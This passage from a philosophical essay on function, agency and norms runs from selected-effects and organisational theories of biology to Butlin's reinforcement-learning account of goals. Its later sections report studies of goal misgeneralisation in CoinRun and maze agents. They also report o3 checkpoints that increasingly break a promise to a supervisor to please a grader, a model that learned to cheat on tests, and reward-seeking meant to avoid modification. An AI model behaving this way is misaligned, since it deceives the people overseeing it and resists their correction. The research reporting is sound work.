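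Christensen and Bickhard's example is a shortsighted primate that lives in a group. It may find less fruit, misread its companions' intentions, or fail to see a predator. Or it may compensate by listening harder and watching the others, and come to little harm. Total heart failure, by contrast, would kill it. Both conditions are malfunctions on the selected-effects theory, and nothing in the theory makes one worse than the other. A selectionist could add that selection for good hearts has been stronger than selection for sharp sight. Christensen and Bickhard answer that the strength of past selection reflects the ancestors' circumstances, whereas the danger to this animal depends on its own circumstances.

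They also discuss passengers who develop blood clots after sitting still through a long flight. The calf muscles normally help to circulate the blood when the legs move. For a selectionist, this is one of the muscles' functions only if selection favoured them for it, and there may be no clear answer when a part does several jobs at once. Why a part is there and what it does are then different questions, and answering one may not help much with the other.

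Christensen and Bickhard's last objection is that the selected-effects theory assumes what it sets out to explain. They argue that selection favours a new trait because it is useful, and that calling something useful already applies a norm. Barandiaran and Egbert similarly say that selection favours a trait because it already has a function in the organism. But selection does not seem to require a prior norm or function. If animals with slightly stronger hearts raise more young, stronger hearts spread, and a selectionist can describe this in terms of numbers alone, without deciding that raising more young is good.

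### The organisational theory of function

Mossio and colleagues try to keep what each side gets right. Like selectionists, they want a function to explain why a trait exists, but they look for the explanation in what the trait does for the system it now belongs to. On their organisational theory, a trait T has a function in a system S if and only if:

- T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S;
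- that organisation helps to produce and maintain T; and
- S is organisationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets these conditions. By pumping, it brings nutrients to the cells, takes waste away, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. This helps the body survive, and the body in turn maintains the heart and makes other organs that do other jobs. The heart exists today partly because it pumped last week, so it is there because it pumps, as Wright's formula requires, and the explanation doesn't mention any ancestors.

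Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues say oxygen is useful but has no function. They also require differentiation, so the parts of a flame don't have functions either, because they all contribute to a single pattern. However, Mossio and colleagues accept that the flame as a whole has norms, because it has to keep itself hot enough or it will go out. Anyone who offered the flame as an objection to enactivism will probably think this concedes the point.

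The organisational account ranks the seriousness of failures better than the selection account does. No human body can do without circulation, but someone who goes blind can find new ways of getting food and moving about, and her body then maintains itself through a somewhat different organisation. The organisational account also lets more lucky benefits count as functions. Mossio and colleagues allow that holding up spectacles may be a secondary function of the nose, if it belongs to a more complex way of life that also maintains the nose. Warming and moistening air is the nose's primary function, because the nose does this in the most basic organisation that maintains it.

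A stopped heart is harder to explain. It no longer contributes to anything, so it fails the first condition and seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Mossio and colleagues reply that each individual belongs to a class of systems with the same kind of organisation, and they judge its parts by how systems of that kind maintain themselves. But then the stopped heart is for pumping partly because of what other hearts do, which weakens the claim that its norm comes from the individual's own present organisation.

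Christensen and Bickhard avoid this problem by starting from needs. They describe a self-maintaining system as a web of processes, each of which can continue only while the others stay within certain limits. When the heart stops, the cells still need nutrients delivered and waste removed, but nothing meets that need. On their account, the unmet need is the basic dysfunction, and whether the heart is failing to do what selection favoured it for is a secondary question.

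### The battery monitor

The delivery robot's battery monitor, which sends the robot to charge at 20 per cent, seems to help keep it running. But nothing the robot does builds or repairs the monitor, so the monitor fails the second condition. It also fails the third, because a factory made the robot's many different parts, and the theory requires the system to make its own.

For a selectionist, the monitor's function is to prevent flat batteries. It derives this function from the designers' intentions, and it may also have a direct function if manufacturers kept fitting such monitors because earlier ones worked. On this view, if the gauge sticks at 15 per cent, the monitor is malfunctioning. On the organisational theory, the monitor has no function in the robot, so the stuck gauge violates no norm of the robot's own.

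The monitor might still have a function in something larger. The courier company earns money from deliveries and pays a technician to replace faulty monitors, so the monitor helps to maintain an organisation that maintains it. Christensen and Bickhard count cities among self-maintaining systems, and a company doesn't seem very different. The norm would then belong to the company. Mossio and colleagues, more cautiously, leave artefacts for later work, but suggest in a footnote that people produce an artefact without having to maintain it continuously. Unlike a heart, which soon decays outside the body, a spare monitor can lie in a drawer for years.

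### The accidental duplicate

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him as he stood nearby, and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson denied that it could mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them.

On the selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart has no function, because it doesn't descend from other hearts. If it stopped, he would die, but no organ would have malfunctioned. For the same reason, his eyes aren't for seeing. If teleosemantics is also right, nothing in his brain represents anything yet, so if he reacts to a blowing sheet of paper as he would to a cat, he hasn't made a mistake.

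Christensen and Bickhard report that Millikan accepted this result for exact doubles in 1989. Neander and Papineau have accepted it too. Garson's comparison with water makes the result less strange. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O, and nobody revises chemistry because of it. Similarly, something could resemble a working heart in every present respect and still not have a heart's function.

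On the organisational theory, Swampman has norms almost immediately, because his heart keeps his body going and his body maintains his heart. The theory's original wording causes a small difficulty, because it also requires the body to have produced the heart, and lightning produced Swampman's. But Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, use a later version that requires only maintenance. They also say that a trait doesn't need a record of past success to have a function. It could perform its function only once in the history of life, provided it lasts long enough to do so.

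Many people will find this answer more natural, since a doctor would treat Swampman's heart attack like anyone else's. But a selectionist can agree that the heart attack is bad for Swampman and needs urgent treatment. The selectionist only denies that Swampman's heart has a function in the sense that explains why hearts exist, since his heart first appeared by coincidence.

New mutations raise the same question more realistically. The first animal with a helpful new trait has no ancestors that had it, so selectionists have to say that the trait helps the animal but has no function until selection has favoured it. On the organisational theory, the trait can have a function from the start.

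The two accounts agree about an accidental duplicate of the delivery robot. Suppose lightning assembles one from a scrapheap. Like the original, it turns towards a charger at 20 per cent charge. But nobody designed its battery monitor or copied it from an earlier one, and the robot doesn't maintain itself, so the monitor has no function on either account.

### A white coat without snow

The opposite case is a trait with a long history of selection that no longer helps the animal. Snowshoe hares turn white for the winter, which hides them from predators in the snow. Shortening days trigger the change, so the hares turn white even in a winter with little snow and stand out against the brown ground.

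A selectionist says that the white coat is for concealment and is failing at it. Godfrey-Smith's version, which looks only at recent selection, gives the same answer, because snow hid white hares until recently. Under his version, the coat would lose this function after enough snowless winters. Mossio and colleagues, following McLaughlin, reply that counting only recent selection leaves fewer awkward cases but doesn't remove their cause. A trait can stop helping before the relevant period ends, however short that period is.

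On the organisational theory, the coat's whiteness had a function, has now lost it, and will regain it if the snow comes back next winter. The fur still has the function of keeping the hare warm. Mossio and colleagues accept that what maintains a system depends on its surroundings, but it seems odd for a function to come and go with the weather. It is also harder to say that anything about the coat has gone wrong, because its colour is simply useless, even though the hare is in danger and its need to stay hidden isn't being met.

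Both descriptions are accurate, but they answer different questions. We need the hare's evolutionary history to explain why it would turn white in a brown field, because nothing in its present situation makes the change sensible. To estimate how likely it is to survive the winter, we need facts about its present situation, and we would need the same facts if the hare had formed by chance and had no ancestors. Heras-Escribano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about enactivism as a whole. They argue that enactivists need evolutionary biology as a complement, because an account of how an organism keeps itself stable can't explain how it came to fit its environment.

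### Attempts to combine the accounts

Denis Walsh's relational theory ties each function to a particular set of selective conditions, past or present. A trait has the function of doing something under those conditions if doing it raises the average fitness of the individuals that have the trait. The hare's white coat therefore has the function of concealment relative to snowy winters but not to snowless ones. This removes much of the conflict between the two accounts. But Mossio and colleagues object that, on this theory, a trait's current function cannot explain why the trait is there. It can help to explain only why later animals will have it, so Walsh gives up the explanation that made functions interesting to selectionists.

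The organisational theory is already partly a hybrid, since it explains a trait's existence by its effects. Its main difficulty is reproduction. Semen does not help maintain the body that makes it, and the offspring it helps create did not make it, so no single organism meets both of the theory's first two conditions. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) compare several ways round this problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

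Gerhard Schlosser counts an effect as a trait's function if, under certain conditions, the effect is necessary for a trait of the same type to exist later. The later trait can be in the same body or a new one, so hearts and semen both have functions. But a tumour that promotes its own growth might have one too. Saborido and colleagues think giving the tumour a function goes against both intuition and scientific usage, and breaks the link between a function and the good of the whole organism.

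Craig Delancey defines function one way for traits that sustain themselves within an organism and another way for traits that reproduce themselves in new organisms. This covers both kinds of trait but gives up a single concept of function. Christensen and Bickhard instead treat a species as a self-maintaining system, with reproduction as the process that maintains it. Delancey objects that a species has no clear boundaries or stable form. This is a difficulty for their view if a self-maintaining system is supposed to mark itself off from its surroundings.

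Saborido and colleagues propose that parent and offspring belong to one "encompassing system", because the same self-maintaining organisation continues through both. This would help the organisational account deal with the salmon that dies after spawning, because her eggs help sustain the organisation that produced her. But the norm would then seem to belong to the encompassing system rather than to the salmon, just as the honeybee's norm would seem to belong to her colony.

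In 2016 Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued that this extension turns the organisational theory into a historical one. On their reading, a donkey's semen has a function because earlier semen helped donkeys to reproduce, and this explains why there is semen now. A selectionist would say much the same, so the charge of idleness would apply to both theories.

Mossio and Saborido reply that every self-maintaining loop looks like a chain when followed through time. The heart helps to maintain the lungs, and a moment later the lungs help to maintain the heart. To describe this as a loop, we have to treat the earlier and later hearts as the same heart and ignore the order of events. They apply the same reasoning to parents and offspring, and allow the contributions that complete the loop to be past, present or future.

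This reply means the theory no longer depends on the past, but it requires semen in different generations to count as the same trait, a result that Artiga and Martínez call "outlandish". It also makes a function a position in a timeless diagram of dependencies, and it isn't obvious that such a position has any more causal power than a history does. Work on the idea has continued. *Conserving Functions across Generations* treats heredity as the conservation of functional parts from one generation to the next, and *The Origin of a Trans-Generational Organization in the Phenomenon of Biogenesis* (Moreno 2019) considers how an organisation spanning generations could have begun among protocells.

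Christensen and Bickhard also suggest a less ambitious compromise. They distinguish serving a function, which means contributing now to a system that keeps itself going, from having a function, which a history of selection may help to determine. This abandons the aim of explaining both why a trait is there and what depends on it with one theory. The delivery robot's battery monitor would then have a function because people designed and copied it, but it would serve none for the robot.

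## What a reward function makes a learning system's goal

The delivery robot's battery monitor has a function, which gives the monitor a purpose but doesn't give the whole robot a goal. Butlin argues that in reinforcement learning, the history of training on rewards does give the whole system a goal, even though an engineer wrote the reward function and the system does nothing to keep itself in existence.

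If Butlin is right, and if such a goal counts as the system's own, then a system can have norms of its own without maintaining itself. But Butlin doesn't argue against enactivism. He sets aside the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues because it focuses on biology, and starts from the work of Fred Dretske.

### Dretske's conditions for action

Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On his theory, a system's outputs of some type B are actions if:

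- internal states of the system, of some type R, correlate with a feature of its environment, E;
- the system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state; and
- it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. It learns this because the state correlates with red pellets, so Dretske says the bird now uses the state to indicate them. He also describes the state as the bird's thought, or belief, that there are red pellets in front of it. The pecking is an action because this thought causes it, and does so because of the thought's content.

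Dennett asked why the link between state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could also have produced it. Butlin answers that without the learning condition, thermostats and flowers that change colour in summer would count as agents. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He admits that Dretske's condition needs more defence than this, but accepts it for the sake of argument.

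Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Machine learning makes that hard to believe, and AlexNet, the image classifier, seems to meet all of his conditions. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. The network learns to give the "panda" category a high probability when this pattern occurs. It learns this because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve the weights that lead from the pattern to the correct label.

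Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak, since AlexNet has a function but doesn't pursue anything. The claim that AlexNet doesn't pursue anything is only a judgement about one case, and someone who accepts Dretske's theory could count AlexNet as a very simple agent. Butlin's argument is more convincing if some difference in how systems learn explains why AlexNet seems to lack a goal.

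### How credit for a reward travels backwards

AlexNet's training procedure supplies the correct label for each picture, and the network's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a program that reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015, receives the pixels on the screen and responds with joystick movements. Its reward is the game score, and nobody tells it which movement was correct. Its movements also affect what appears on the screen next, so a movement that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a place where it can score.

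DQN deals with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received. Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the action that looks best in the next state. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action the agent has just taken.

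Suppose a delivery robot that learns this way has two options at the depot. It can stop at a charger, for a reward of 0, and then make a delivery, for a reward of 10. Or it can drop a leaflet next door, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5, so the robot adds half of each error to the old estimate.

The first time the robot takes the charger route, stopping at the charger gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the value of stopping there stays at 0. The delivery gives an error of 10, so its value rises to 5. The second time, stopping at the charger leads to a state in which the best action is worth 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the value rises to 2.25. The delivery's error is now 10 − 5 = 5, which raises its value to 7.5.

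| Estimated value of | After one try | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling at the charger | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Making the delivery | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Dropping the leaflet | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

After two tries, stopping at the charger already has a higher value than dropping the leaflet can ever have, although the charger has never produced a reward. A robot that learned only from immediate rewards would always prefer the leaflet, but this one comes to prefer the charger because of the later rewards it makes possible.

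Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. AlexNet couldn't acquire it even if its answers affected which pictures came next, because its training compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture.

### From functions to goals

On Butlin's "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. A process that includes learning has led it to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs.
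2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

The learning itself must be sensitive to instrumental value. If a programmer worked out the quickest way through a maze and wrote it into a robot, each turn would help the robot reach the exit, but the robot wouldn't have learned to turn for that reason. For the same reason, a program that finds the best route using a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either.

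The instrumental view doesn't require any particular method. DQN and R-Max both choose actions for what they lead to, but they work differently. DQN carries credit for a reward back to earlier actions. R-Max learns which state tends to follow each action and how much reward each state brings, then searches ahead for the best series of actions.

Butlin uses this difference in learning to separate functions from goals. Like Shea, he thinks learning from feedback can create functions, much as natural selection does. In both cases, an entity has features that determine how it responds to inputs, its outputs affect an environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features last. A feature's function is to have whatever effect caused it to last. For example, the combination of weights that leads from AlexNet's panda pattern to the right label has such a function.

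A goal requires more. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes the next input as well as the reward. The system uses information about how both depend on its outputs, and changes in ways that generally make greater reward more likely. An explanation of why DQN moves left can therefore refer to what that move contributes to reward over a whole game. The goal belongs to the whole system, not to a part of it, because the whole system plays the game.

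This answers the question about parts and wholes better than the selected-effects theory does alone. But a goal in Butlin's sense is only a standard by which a whole system's outputs succeed or fail. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or even for an animal to act deliberately rather than from habit.

### Frozen systems and imitators

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and then run it with a fixed policy. If an agent were defined as any system that can still learn in the right way, the trained system would stop being an agent once its policy was fixed, while an untrained system that acted at random would count as one. Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by how they came about. On this definition, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and remains one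 after it stops learning.

On Butlin's account, the robot that keeps its old speed on icy pavements still has the goal its training gave it, just as a stopped heart still has its function. It therefore fails by its own goal as well as by the engineer's standard.

He considers defining action by what happens at the time of the action, such as reasoning about which output to produce. His main objection is that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much such reasoning, so the definition would not easily distinguish them. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that a definition of action should distinguish them.

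Training history also determines whether an imitator counts as an agent. Suppose engineers record what a reward-trained robot does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second robot to do the same. Both robots now stop at the charger before making a delivery, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent. The value of charging first helps explain the second robot's behaviour too, but only because it explains the behaviour that was recorded. The second robot's own learning depended only on whether its outputs matched the recordings.

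Christensen and Bickhard's complaint about idle histories applies here, since the two robots behave identically but only one has a goal. Butlin accepts a similar result for Swampman, who on his view wouldn't be an agent at first. If both robots kept learning by their original methods and the charger moved, the first could learn a new route from its rewards, while the second would need new recordings. If both stopped learning, only their past would distinguish them. Whether that is enough for only one to have a goal depends on whether the aim is to explain how they came to behave as they do or to predict what they will do next.

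### Language models since 2022

Butlin reached the same conclusion about the basic language models of 2022, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They were trained to predict the next word of existing text, so their predictions during training had no effect on the words that followed. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its input, and choosing one word for the sake of later ones would be useful, but its training never gave it the chance to learn this. Even if a model had learned to look several words ahead, Butlin wouldn't call that agency if it served only to predict the next word.

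He said a language model would need both training in which its outputs affected its later inputs and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. He mentioned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on users' judgements, but did not assess it separately.

Such training has since become common. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) describes the typical objective:

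J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, and y is the model's full response, a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). R is a score from 0 to 1, given only when the response is complete. E stands for the average over prompts and responses, and training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to raise the average score. An early token can therefore become more likely because later tokens raise the score.

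This is rather like Monte Carlo control, a simpler form of reinforcement learning. A system completes many runs, records the total reward that followed each action, and favours the actions with the highest averages. It never represents which state an action leads to. Butlin says Monte Carlo control is still enough for agency, because the consequences of each action influence what the system learns.

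Whether training on single responses is enough to make a model an agent depends on what counts as an output. If every token is an output, the model learns to produce some outputs for the sake of others. If the whole response is one output, the model is closer to a gambler choosing among slot machines, whose choice affects the payout but not which machines are available next. Butlin says systems that solve such "bandit" problems generally aren't agents. He also treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, so he might say the same about a model that learned only from single responses.

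Training on tasks with several steps mostly removes this doubt. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that bring multi-step decision-making into training. Suppose a model learns to fix a program by running it, reading the error message and trying again, and receives a reward if the program works in the end. Each error message depends on what the model did before, and the reward depends on the whole series of steps. The model seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions, at least for the behaviour that this training produced. Its other outputs may still come from predicting text, and on his account those wouldn't be actions.

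A system can meet these conditions and still lack more demanding kinds of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this shows only that such a system calculates the value of possible outcomes. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or rejecting them.

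*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that all agency requires the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. DQN learns how valuable its actions are without learning what they lead to, so it would presumably fail this test, while R-Max might pass. But these disputes are mostly about how much a system must be able to do, and they don't settle whether the standard it meets is its own.

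### Who sets the criteria

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions about a system's autonomy: whether it can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the system or are imposed by someone else. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and the paper recommends that the field take up enactivist ideas.

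| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Are the criteria its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, and language models that learn by predicting text | No, it needs external signals such as labels | No |
| Classical planning | No, it only checks whether conditions fixed in advance have been met | No |
| Control systems | Yes, by how close they are to a target now | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by what its actions led to over time | No |

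Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning a significant shift because a control system can register how far it is from its target, but a reward learner can also register whether an earlier action was worthwhile given its results. They still answer the second question the same way for every kind of system, because the reward function defines success from outside. This is explicit in the usual mathematics, which treats the reward function as part of the environment.

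Their conclusion about language models applies to models that learn to imitate human text. Models that learn from rewards on long tasks seem to belong in the table's last row.

Rafiee and Sutton also discuss attempts to make the criteria less external. Some systems receive an internal reward for learning progress, such as getting better at predicting or controlling something, so nobody has to specify what they should explore. Others construct new objectives from their experience. Rafiee and Sutton say these methods fix the standards of success less rigidly in advance, but no system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

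Their argument depends mainly on this last requirement, because the fact that an engineer wrote the norm establishes only where its content came from. A defender of Butlin could reject the requirement and point out that evolution also sets an animal's goals from outside.

Rafiee and Sutton's objection also assumes that the trained system succeeds or fails by the criteria in the reward function. Training could set a different norm. The engineer may have intended something that the reward function doesn't capture, or the system may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with reward during training.

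### A coin at the end of the level

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways a system's goal can differ from what its designers want. In goal misspecification, designers reward something other than what they want, as when engineers reward a robot for speed but forget to reward gentleness. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that seems right in training but later proves wrong. This can happen even if the reward function is perfect.

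*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental examples of misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, and in all of them the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

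The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way did collect the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. But a character often runs into a coin on its way to the end, and the agent did only 3.63 per cent better than the paper's comparison. The paper suggests that the agent may have done better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

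Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, an actor that chose movements and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the reward depended on the coin. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

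This complicates Rafiee and Sutton's first and second questions. The system evaluated its situation, but by a standard that matched neither the reward function nor its own movements.

One could say the agent's real goal is to move right, since it pursues that goal so competently. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in roughly these terms. They compare the probability of a system's path if the system is an agent pursuing some goal with the path's probability if the system is only following fixed reactions. In a small test on a grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong place came from an agent, compared with 0.067 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

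But this method needs assumptions about which goals are likely in the first place, and Langosco and colleagues admit that useful assumptions are generally hard to find. It also identifies the goal that best fits the behaviour. If that goal is automatically the right standard, an agent can hardly ever have learned the wrong thing by its own standard, because whatever it does competently becomes its goal.

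Butlin's account allows for that error. The agent learned to run right because doing so led to greater reward. On his account, its goal is therefore reward, and it fails by that goal when it runs past a coin. The drawback is that nothing in the agent responds to this failure. The critic's values don't fall when the character misses the coin, and nobody trains the agent further during the tests.

The case resembles that of the frog that snaps at lead pellets, whose detector might be for food or for small dark moving things. Here, the coin produced the agent's reward, but the agent learned to respond to position. Millikan's approach would favour the coin, and Neander's would favour the position. The two went together in every training level, so the record of rewards doesn't show which one the agent's habit is for. But the rest of the set-up favours the coin, because if the coin had been elsewhere,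 the reward would have been there too.

Even with that fact, we can't tell whether the system's goal is the coin or the reward signal itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a system that learns to predict whether code is correct. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or which label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on faulty code that would fool the engineer.

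### When training can separate the candidates

Designers can often prevent misgeneralisation by varying the training. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

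In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how common the unusual levels have to be for training to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score may never correct such a small loss. They proved more generally that if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as good enough.

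They tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training kept teaching the mouse to go to the corner rather than to the cheese until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. The share of levels needed to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one was about the same in the second kind of maze and about 1 per cent in the third.

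Abel Sadek and colleagues then tried training methods based on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level. An adversary looks for levels where the mouse's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high when the cheese is somewhere else, so it meets more of those levels. The strongest version was given the best possible score for each level, and it worked even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual to begin with. Without those scores, the methods were usually still better than ordinary training, but they didn't always prevent misgeneralisation, and in the most complex environment one of them did worse than ordinary training.

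These results suggest that a reward function alone doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue. Under the same rule, 1 point for the cheese, some mice learned to go to the cheese and others to the corner, depending on how the designers mixed the levels. The experiments also depend on the reward remaining reliable in the unusual levels. If the designers reward the wrong thing there, more varied training will teach the system to follow the reward function more closely instead of doing what they intended.

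### Following the grader

The CoinRun agent had no representation of reward as such. A language model may have one, since it can learn from text what rewards are and what graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs, are. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Scoring well doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking, because a model that simply does what its developers want will also score well whenever the grader rewards that.

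The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers didn't state these preferences in a prompt because a model might not believe them or might recognise a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

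They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, all without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if the documents implied the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if they implied it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

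Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in tests of coding style. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, while its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. They also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests to score well. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

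This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do what it believes will be rewarded, even against its developers' wishes. The evidence comes from particular tasks and from versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may vary by type of task. Still, the late version of o3 fits Butlin's description better than the CoinRun agent does, since reward explains what it learned and also seems to guide what it does.

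The result also fits the enactivist's objection. When the documents changed what the model believed about the grader, its choice about the promise mostly changed too, much as a thermostat responds to its dial. The model took both standards, honesty and finishing the task, from someone else. Its tendency to do whatever the grader rewarded stayed the same, so if the late version has a norm of its own, that tendency is the most likely candidate.

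Even that is uncertain, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Both kinds would follow the grader in these tests. In the second kind, training would have fixed the other objective as the norm, and the tests wouldn't reveal what it was.

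## Whether training text, instructions and system prompts give a language model norms

A language model's answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a few weeks. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital. That answer is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to produce the word that people would most probably write next, because most people are still writing "Warsaw".

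Anyone can hold the model to either standard. Williams follows Shea in using the feedback that stabilised the model's behaviour to identify which standard belongs to its own task. A language model usually gets this feedback in stages, which don't all reinforce the same behaviour.

### An improbable word or a false statement

The first stage, pre-training, uses a very large body of text. The training procedure gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable in that context. If the passage reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the adjustment makes "Sydney" more probable, just as it would have done for "Canberra" if the passage had named it instead. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to continue text in probable ways.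 By that standard, a false statement is an error only if it is also improbable.

That claim is about the whole model, and its parts may have their own functions. Williams points out that a model might keep track of the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To write as someone who is bad at geography, it could first identify the right city and then choose a different one. The internal state that tracks capitals would be wrong if it indicated Sydney, even when "Sydney" was the best prediction.

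*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) examines whether a state in a text-only model can be about cities. The best-known argument that it can't is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus has never encountered coconuts, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the castaway who reads it. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it too has only received text.

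The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) answers with two conditions from teleosemantics. A state represents something in the world if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing, and if a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. The states of a model trained on text about coconuts can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with coconuts wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from what others say and write, although only the model learns everything this way. Training is supposed to meet the second condition because it preserves internal states that help the model succeed at its task, much as competition preserves some synapses in Garson's account.

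In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept this argument and apply it to a real case. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. If the pattern's function is to represent the bridge, then becoming active in response to something else is an error. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. They got the effect they wanted, but the pattern was misrepresenting the conversation by the standard of its function.

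Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim only tentatively for pre-training alone. Their best case is a model trained only to predict moves in a board game. Researchers have found states in such models that encode the position on the board and affect the predicted move. Tracking the board helps to predict legal moves, so training presumably favoured those states because they track it. But ordinary text has much looser rules, and a model can often predict it from which words tend to occur together.

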